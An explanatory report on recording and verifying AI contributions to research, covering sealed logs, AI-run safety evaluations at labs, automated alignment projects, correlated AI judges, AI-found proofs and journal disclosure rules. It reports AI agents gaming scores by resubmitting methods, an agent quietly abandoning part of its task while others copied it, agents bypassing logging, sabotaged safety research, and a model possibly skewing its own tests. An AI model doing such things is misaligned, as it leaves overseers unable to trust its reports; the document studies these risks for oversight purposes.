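Figuera proposes something similar for an agent's dealings with other services. The service that receives a request signs a receipt of what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner then has a record that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But this covers only requests to services that issue receipts, so an agent that edited a scoring script on the researcher's computer would leave no receipt.

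A simpler record is a label on a commit, which is a set of changes that a developer saves in a project's history with a short message. Some coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can add a line to the message that names the AI as a co-author. A reviewer can then search the history for changes the AI helped make. The label covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote, and a developer can delete it or turn it off. Signing the commit doesn't reliably show whether the AI wrote it either, because an agent that works through a researcher's account may sign with the researcher's key.

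### What a sealed log can't show

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes the limits of what a seal proves. A hash held by an outsider can show that a record existed and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not automatically show who wrote the record or that its contents are true. If the scoring script skips blank answers and produces an inflated 81%, the log will record 81% and the seal will preserve the wrong figure.

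A seal also can't show that the log includes everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that detects any deletion, alteration or reordering of recorded events but is explicitly not designed to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. An agent could bypass the logging software when it runs a command, and the missing entry would leave no gap in the chain.

The researcher can do this on a larger scale without altering the log. They could give an agent the same three sentences of instructions in five separate runs, keep a sealed log of each, and submit only the log with the best result. Every entry in it would be genuine and every hash would match, but the reviewer would not know about the other four runs.

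Zhao recommends checking the agent's log against an independent record that no relevant action can bypass. Each logged run should appear in the cluster's list of jobs, and each job in the list should appear in the log. This would reveal the other four attempts if they took place on the same cluster, but not if the researcher had rented computers elsewhere, since an auditor can't request records from a service they don't know about.

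## Safety research done by AI systems

AI companies use safety research to decide how to train their models and whether to release them. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. If the tests behind that judgement were wrong, the safeguards may be too weak.

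Outsiders can check only some of this research, because few people outside a company can test a model it hasn't released. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that, even with Anthropic's planned changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition by the blogger thezvi, a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have requested an outside review of that edition but had not.

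An AI agent that reviews studies of hormone therapy probably has no stake in the answer. This is less clear when a model helps to test itself or its successor, because the results can lead the company to retrain or restrict the model being tested. Even a model with no stake in the results can misjudge the answers it grades. For instance, a model that tends to agree with people may not recognize the error when another model agrees with a mistaken user, and so may give that answer a good grade.

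### What the laboratories disclose

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation. At this stage, AI agents improve models' scores on alignment measures, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour, while people set the goals and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. But even the agents' routine tasks involve judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what it sees and how to present the results, and the people who write the assessment rely on those choices.

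Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much of its safety research is done this way. OpenAI estimates that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but that figure covers all of its research. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

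In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on capabilities and safety released with the model in February, Anthropic acknowledged using Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It added that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

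This disclosure is unusually frank, but it doesn't identify which results Opus 4.6 analysed or which code it fixed. The card contains dozens of scores, so readers have to apply the warning to all of them equally. Anthropic did not think the risk was significant, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. But some of the results behind that finding may have come from the infrastructure that Opus 4.6 helped to debug. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticises the card for acknowledging this circularity without resolving it. Listing the affected evaluations would not have resolved it either, but would have shown which results were free of the problem.

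The August Risk Report, as thezvi describes it, is more specific about which model does which job. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 monitor how people and agents use models inside the company, and researchers read about 50 of the most concerning records a week. Opus 4.8 reviews code changes, and a Claude Mythos model looks for training tasks that might reward power seeking. The report also includes Claude's own review of it. But a reader who doubts a particular conclusion still can't look up which model produced the evidence for it.

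### An alignment project run by Claude

Anthropic's research papers can be much more informative than its safety reports. In the project Anthropic published in April, agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

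A larger project followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, write the code and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was:

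> share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model went from 0.40 to 0.85, the method had closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. These ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

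The size of Claude's lead is harder to judge. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on average and that six researchers' proposals closed 20%. But it also reports that Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one, so some of the human proposals must have been far worse than others. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

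Claude models also did most of the checking:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the behaviours and checking the benchmarks | People |
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing methods and writing the code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Testing the trained models in open-ended conversations and grading them | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
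| Searching the agents' records for cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

For each benchmark, people read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the right behaviour. Some safeguards didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks, and the operating system kept the agents from accessing the hidden test data.

Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from these 39 attempts. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that one Claude model found in the work of others, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

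The project kept good records of its failures. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze so that the agent couldn't revise its reasons after seeing the score. Approval applied only to the exact code that the monitor had read. Because of these records, readers know the project made 1,601 attempts, whereas the reviewer of the imaginary paper on medical exams never learned about the 60 runs behind it.

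Detailed results also let a reader correct a summary. Anthropic's announcement said the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". In the full paper, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capabilities check did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

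### Shared blind spots

When one model writes the code, another approves it and a third grades the result, the number of flaws that all three miss depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If each misses 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.8%, or eight in 1,000. If they all miss the same 20%, 200 in 1,000 will get through.

Models from one family probably fall in between. The likely reason, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), is that they often share training data and gaps in knowledge, so a judge may give a high score to an error that other models in its family also fail to recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made substantially more similar errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture.

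A judge from another company helps, but less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which sounds small. A standard formula shows what it does to a panel:

> effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The more accurate judges had even more errors in common, including when they came from different companies.

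Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a worse result with nine leading models from seven families, which were worth about two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost. The models were mostly judging whether one sentence followed from another, so the figure may be different for judges that compare a paper with its code. Even so, a laboratory shouldn't count agreement among several Claude models as several confirmations, and adding GPT and Gemini would only partly fix that. (The two judges of *Into the Unknown*, from rival companies, did disagree about some papers, so a second company's model can add something.)

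People may notice things that every model misses, but they can't be relied on to do so. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) reported that people given full research transcripts were little better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work.

### Recalling the work of an unreliable model

A project's records are worth keeping even if auditors can't tell from them whether to trust the project. People often discover a model's faults later, while using it for something else. A laboratory with good records can then look up which research the model contributed to, just as a carmaker can look up which cars have brakes from a faulty batch.

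Suppose a laboratory publishes a safety report with 40 claims about a new model. An older model, version 2.1, did some of the work. A month later, an engineer finds that version 2.1 often ignores how long conversations end when it grades them, so it misses deception that comes late.

The laboratory's records link each claim to the files behind it, and each file to the model version that produced it. The search starts from version 2.1 and finds every file it generated, then everything that used those files, and so on until it reaches the report. It finds 12 claims, and the other 28 have no connection with version 2.1. The table shows four of the 12, and one of the 28:

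| Claim | What version 2.1 did | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| The new model deceived users in 2% of long conversations | Graded the conversations | Grade them again |
| Deception has halved since the last model | Nothing directly, but the calculation uses the 2% | Recalculate |
| The new model refused 94% of harmful requests | Wrote a script that removed duplicates; people did the grading | Check the script |
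| Releasing the new model carries a low risk | Nothing directly, but the people who wrote this relied on the first two claims | Reconsider |
| The new model answered 88% of maths questions correctly | Nothing | Leave it alone |

The laboratory still has the 600 long conversations, of which Version 2.1 had marked 12 (2%) as deceptive. A different model grades them again, people read a sample, and the count rises to 30 (5%). People who graded the last model's conversations had found deception in 4%, so deception had risen slightly, although the report claimed it had halved. The people who called the risk low now have a specific reason to reconsider, perhaps within days of the engineer's discovery.

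Suppose the laboratory kept no such records. Its staff know they used version 2.1 for about six weeks, along with two other versions, but the result files list the grader only as "judge". Some people remember which version they used and others guess. All 40 claims are in doubt, much as all 49 pages of the Roundup review came into doubt when nobody could say who wrote which part.

The laboratory could redo everything, but if it has deleted the conversations, it would first have to rerun the tests. With a release already out, it might be tempted to redo only the claims that obviously involve long conversations. It would then correct the 2% but could easily miss the claim that deception had halved, because that claim doesn't mention a conversation or a grader.

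Anthropic has already searched its old evaluation transcripts for incidents it had missed. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of several incidents took place in April 2026, and nobody noticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Because it had kept the transcripts, it could find incidents it hadn't known to look for. But Casar's office objects that nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Old transcripts are also little help until somebody has a reason to search them.

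### How far a recall has to reach

When a laboratory finds a fault in a version of an AI model, it may search for the research claims that could be affected, but the search can return too many to be useful. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a search for every claim that depends in any way on Claude's work would probably return nearly all of Anthropic's claims. A record of what each version did at each step can narrow the search. If the fault affects only grading, the laboratory can start with the claims that the version graded. If it no longer trusts the version at all, it also has to recheck the code, and the record can only help it decide what to check first.

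The search must also cover what agents pass to each other. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an Anthropic alignment project in which an agent decided to stop doing part of its task and wrote this in a notebook it shared with other agents. Several of them then did the same, and the automated scores continued to look normal. People found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. A search for the first agent's results would have missed the agents that followed its example. Agents in Chen and colleagues' project also read each other's findings and built on each other's code, so a mistake in one method could spread to many later ones.

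A fault can spread even further through training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the alignment of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic later found a fault in Sonnet 5, it would need to examine those examples, the model trained on them, and any research that model had done since.

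Anthropic plans to build much of what this would require. The August Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, sets a goal of "eyes on everything", in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for problems. The company is not yet close to this, in thezvi's view. Such logs would let Anthropic find everything a faulty version had done. To find which published claims relied on that version, the company would also have to link each sentence in its safety reports to the log entries that support it.

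## Claims that can be checked without knowing who made them

One objection to every rule about provenance is that a claim is true or false whoever made it, so readers should judge the claim and ignore its maker. On this view, disclosure doesn't help a reviewer judge a sound paper, and it can do harm, because a reviewer who learns that an AI did the analysis may unfairly mark the paper down.

The objection is strongest in mathematics, where a finished proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the counterexample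 is a map of three-dimensional space that has the required determinant but can't be reversed.

Checking this takes some computer algebra to calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. They didn't need to know how many other maps Claude had tried. The 54 unreported runs in the imaginary project matter because luck could have produced its result, but a counterexample is valid even if someone found it by luck.

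### How a proof checker works

Most proofs are much harder to check than a single map. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one would:

1. Define "even": a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k.
2. State the theorem: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
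3. Write the proof: a = 2j and b = 2k, so a + b = 2(j + k), and j + k is the whole number that the definition requires.
4. Run the checker. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms.

Lean's guarantee depends on its kernel and the axioms, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote a given step. An author who can't prove a step can write "sorry" in place of the proof, but Lean then marks the theorem as incomplete. Auditors also look for extra axioms, because one false axiom can make it possible to prove anything.

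The kernel can't test whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. If step 1 mistakenly allowed k to be a fraction, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even, because 7 is twice 3.5. Somebody has to read the definitions and the theorem and decide whether they match the paper.

Reading the statement of a formal proof and the definitions behind it is usually far less work than reading the proof. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, and that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read all of them, but a mathematician can read the statement and definitions.

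### Two results from late 2026

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator, in this problem, is a rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space without stretching anything by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves its points outside it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of space with both lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long.

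ICMJE would not accept Claude as an author, but that does not affect whether Claude's operator works as a counterexample. Anyone who judged the question by reputation would have got it wrong. The mathematician Per Enflo, who had built an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on a Banach space (a more general kind of space that need not have angles), wrote in 2023 that every operator on a Hilbert space does have one, which Claude's theorem contradicts.

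*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what is left for people to do after Lean accepts a proof. The auditors first read the formal statement to see which kind of space it was about, and found that it was correctly about Hilbert spaces. If it had been about Banach spaces, Lean would have certified something that mathematicians had known since the 1980s.

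They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without it, and Lean rejected the altered version. They then checked the original proof with three separately written kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. All three accepted the proof, which contains no "sorry" and uses only the three standard axioms.

The second result is a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) give a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "entirely generated" the main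 ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

A reader who works through the proof can ignore that statement, but someone without the time learns from it that three specialists have checked the argument. So provenance is useful even in mathematics, as a substitute for checking.

### Who gets the credit

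People can still argue about who deserves credit for a correct proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. This solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

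The proof is about a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but Scientific American reported that many experts had imagined the problem without one, and that some might say OpenAI had used a loophole. Lean can't settle that disagreement, because it is about which statement matters.

The outside force is also central to the dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately with Alpöge. They used several language models, including OpenAI's, to extend a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 15 August they had a similar result, with a smooth outside force, for the related Euler equations. Live Science reports that Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else taking this approach, so he says hearing that OpenAI's proof also used a force was "a bright red flag". He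 asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on user data, which might have included the pair's prompts. He says he didn't get an answer and doesn't know whether the company used their data.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company started on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and says it realised only later that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It gave separate groups of agents each official version of the problem, including those with an outside force. If this account is right, the agents could have reached the forced version without a hint. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and does not intend to claim the prize.

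The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to deprive one of the mathematicians of credit and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

OpenAI wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Smithsonian Magazine quoted a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts to the company's coding tool over the last two months could not have influenced the system. Both statements could be true, because the pair had been using language models for longer than two months.

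Nobody can tell from the proof alone where its method came from. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and these might show how the successful group reached the method, but not what the model had already learned in training. To check that, an outsider would need a dated record of the training data, which only OpenAI could supply.

Where training data isn't in dispute, a much shorter record can be enough to settle credit. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) explains that its author had a proof for one type of network and gave it to GPT-6 Astra, which extended it to all networks. He got the starting point for his algorithm from a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, and asked Astra to try it. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the Lean formalization, and Astra reviewed the code. A proof checker would not have revealed Gawrychowski's contribution.

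By contrast, *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says the authors developed the ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". This is a proper disclosure, but readers can't tell from it whether the ideas came from the authors or the model.

### Who understands the proof

Mathematicians can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and is married to Aaronson, told him that the proof of the conjecture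 read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

She spent the following weeks studying it with help from GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on it, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic*.

Few AI-written proofs will get that much attention from an expert. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worry about authors who use AI to solve an important problem and then can't explain the solution or why anyone cared about the problem. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out STOC's experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all papers carry their authors' names and go online when submitted. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should say how, and the organizers suggest a paragraph on "AI methodology" even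 in papers that used none. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human, so Claude could not submit its paper on invariant subspaces there under its own name.

Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to make the slides, but an author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do, they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, "with no consideration of the technical merits of the paper".

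That is the opposite of judging a claim on its merits. STOC defends it by saying that a conference is a place for researchers to meet as well as a way to select papers, and that a speaker who can't answer basic questions is little use to the audience. This is reasonable for a conference, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what is true, because a good mathematician may give a poor talk and someone who understands very little could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they may be impractical with so many submissions. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and its public list has 1,665, about twice the number in each of the previous two years.

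A video can't show who did the work, either. Moshkovitz could presumably make an excellent one about a proof she had no part in. This hardly matters for a proof, since anyone who studies it closely enough can answer questions about why it is true. But studying a paper isn't enough to work out why an agent left a measurement out of an experiment.

### When checking gets more expensive

Readers can judge a claim on its merits only if they can afford to check it. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Checking a proof in Lean can cost very little by comparison, and Go Check Yourself ran its audit of Claude's proof on a PC. For most research, the difference between the cost of producing a result and the cost of checking it is much smaller. The less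 a reader can afford to check, the more they need a record of how the work was done.

Code that anyone can rerun is still fairly quick to check. If each model in the imaginary project takes an hour to train, a sceptical reader can train 20 new pairs, with and without data cleaning, in less than two days. If the model trained on cleaned data does better in nearly every pair, the reader needn't worry that the original six runs were lucky.

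But the new runs would use the agent's scoring script, which skips blank answers, so someone still has to read the code, just as with the definitions in Lean. If each model took a month to train on 1,000 processors, hardly anyone would train another pair, and readers would have to rely on the run log.

A physical experiment can be slow to repeat however much money a reader has. Suppose an agent running a robotic laboratory tests whether a new coating protects steel. It keeps 40 plates in salt spray for nine months, discards six as contaminated and reports that the coating halved the rust. Another laboratory would need nine months to repeat this. If it found no benefit, readers still wouldn't know whether the first laboratory had been lucky, had used a weaker spray, or had thrown out six coated plates that had rusted badly. A reader with a reliably timestamped log could check in minutes whether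 the agent discarded the plates before or after it measured the rust.

A literature review is often quicker to repeat than such an experiment, but repeating it may not settle whether its conclusion is right. If a second reviewer reads the same 200 studies and reaches a different conclusion, readers have to choose between two opinions. This is why it mattered who had written the Roundup review.

Records can make part of a review checkable. If an agent saves its search terms, the studies it excluded and its reason for excluding each one, a reader can check the reasons for ten exclusions in an afternoon, whereas repeating the whole review might take months. The reader still has to decide whether it was right to give three small studies more weight than one large one. A reader who can't judge the studies has little to go on except who made that decision and who gave the instructions.

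## What a journal or laboratory could require

Some journals give authors an AI declaration with only two blanks to fill in. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reproduces an example from the *Journal of Econometrics*, in which authors enter the name of the tool and their reason for using it. The rest is fixed wording stating that they reviewed and edited the content "as needed" and take full responsibility for it. The researcher in the imaginary project could complete this in a minute without telling a reviewer where the 81% came from.

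Other rules and proposals would give the reviewer more information. They differ in what goes into the record, whether a person or a program fills it in, and whether anyone else can verify it.

### Rules at conferences and preprint servers

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose their use of AI in papers submitted to the 2027 conference. Every paper needs a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and authors enter some of the same information in the submission form. They must disclose AI help with tasks such as refining hypotheses, designing experiments, cleaning data and interpreting results. The sample wording also has authors name the tasks on this list for which they did not use AI. An author who uses that wording would have to lie to hide AI help with a listed task, which is harder than leaving it out.

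Some of the list's distinctions are odd. ICLR requires authors to disclose when an AI implemented their method, but only recommends disclosing when it created or edited code or suggested experimental parameters. The imaginary agent's change to the scoring script could fall under either rule. ICLR may reject a paper without review if a model introduced a substantial falsehood, but someone has to notice the falsehood first. According to STOC, ICLR has 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

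Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, also wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures, and opens the essay with one. In two sentences, the disclosure lists what GPT-5.6 Sol did, down to supplying words when Kretschmer could remember only their definitions, and states that all of the writing is human. Writing a detailed disclosure therefore need not be a great burden when a person has done most of the work and remembers it.

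Many authors disclose little about their use of AI. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 recent articles in journals with AI disclosure policies, chosen because their topic, methods or style suggested that the authors might have used AI. Fourteen had a disclosure. Eight of these were vague acknowledgements, five gave more detail that nobody could verify, and one documented enough for a reader to partly reconstruct what the AI did. The preprint's term for this is "paper compliance", meaning that authors satisfy the rule without giving anyone a way to hold them accountable. The sample is too small and selective to show how common this is in general. A longer form probably wouldn't solve the problem, since authors could fill it in just as vaguely.

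In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission itself contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Research Information reports examples from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. They include a made-up reference and a leftover note that the data in a table is illustrative and the author should "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a ban, and authors can appeal, according to TechSpot (2026). After the year, a banned author has to publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before returning to arXiv.

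This rule requires no declarations, and anyone can check the evidence. But it catches only careless authors, because someone who deletes the note and keeps the illustrative numbers won't be caught.

According to Dietterich's statement, which FlowingData reproduces, such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Without records, that is a reasonable conclusion, and arXiv can't investigate further. Its volunteer moderators have too much work to read run logs. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month as a stopgap.

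The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, asked some authors for records. They allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, then ran a detector on the submissions. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total. For another 123 papers, they gave the authors until 15 June to prove that they had complied (NeurIPS, 2026). The authors had to supply three versions: one from before the AI edits, one from just after the main AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

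The organisers expect this kind of audit trail to become the default. It is far better evidence than a declaration, but the track's published policy only required authors to state how they used AI, and did not mention keeping drafts. An honest author who had overwritten the same file for two months would have struggled to produce the three versions, although the organisers were willing to consider equivalent evidence. Journals that want records have to say so before the work begins.

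### Proposals for fuller records

In April 2026 the Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* introduced a small text file for AI declarations, which authors keep in the same folder as their code, data or paper. In it, they list the AI tools and versions, what they used each for, roughly how much of the work the AI did, and who is responsible. Because the file has a fixed format, a program can check it and flag problems, such as a file that denies any AI use but lists three models. The center estimates that adding the file takes about five minutes.

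A consistent file can still be wrong. The center's blog post includes its own declaration, which lists Gemini 3.1 as helping with drafting and editing, the balance of work as "mostly_human", and the method of estimating that balance as "self_reported". This may well be right, but nobody outside the center could check it. According to the AI Declaration Format site, honest, approximate declarations are fine and much better than none. That seems sensible for describing how people work, but an approximate declaration would not help a reviewer trace the 81%.

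Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, proposed a more ambitious record in July, the AI Provenance Passport. It would cover six domains:

- which AI system the authors used, and on what terms they had access to it
- the stage of research, the task, and how autonomously the system worked
- what data and other material the system received
- what the authors did with its output
- who verified the output and who is responsible for it
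- what safeguards protected integrity, privacy and reproducibility

The Passport would have a short public summary, data that other systems can read, and restricted evidence for audits. Authors would record more when the AI's work mattered more to the result, the AI acted more independently, or the risks were higher. The draft disclosure standard that the International Science Council (2026) hosts also calls for proportionate disclosure. Reviewers, editors and publishers would complete Passports for their own AI use.

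Nobody has yet shown that the Passport works. Mohiyeddini calls for pilots to measure how long it takes to complete and how accurate the entries are, and acknowledges that the Passport can't prevent deliberate misconduct.

Luo and colleagues found that their auditor did much better with logs and code than with papers alone, and they want journals and conferences to require both for any manuscript that an automated research system generated. But it is hard to decide which manuscripts those are, because a researcher who rewrites the abstract can call the paper their own. Authors already lose trust when they admit to heavy AI use, and extra paperwork would give them another reason not to admit it. It would be better to require logs and code for every paper based on computation, whether a person or an AI did the work.

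Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want such a requirement for all empirical papers. They found sharing code alone inadequate. They cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from security conferences, in which 40% came with artifacts and only 44% of those artifacts ran. Even code that runs might not have produced the numbers in the paper.

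They built a tool, K-Veritas, to record the run itself. The researcher types a short prefix before the usual command. The tool then saves what the program prints, hashes the code, and measures the computer's activity every second. At the end, it sends a single hash of the whole record to an outside service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The data stay on the researcher's machine.

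K-Veritas also registers every run when it ends, including those that fail, so a reviewer of the imaginary paper would learn that there had been 60. A researcher could still hide runs by starting them without the tool, and someone who altered the computer's operating system could feed it false measurements. Keita and Homan accept that determined cheats will find ways around it, but they argue that it makes faking a result harder. At present anyone with a text editor can invent one, whereas with K-Veritas they would have to run a real computation or tamper with the machine.

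A small conference has already tried checking results one by one. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes the process for 36 papers accepted by STAI-X 2026. For each table or figure, authors gave the command that reproduces it, the expected output and running time, and anything the code can't reproduce. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes checking each result, and people decided which of the issues it raised should go to the authors. A paper with an unresolved issue could not appear in the proceedings.

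The agent checked 133 tables and figures, and people approved 20 complaints about ten papers. The authors supplied missing code, fixed errors or explained what they had meant, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 complaints, though in some cases nobody had reproduced the full result. In 85 of the checks, the agent could not generate any new output, but it judged that the authors had nothing to fix in 68 of these. For example, a run might take longer than the time allowed.

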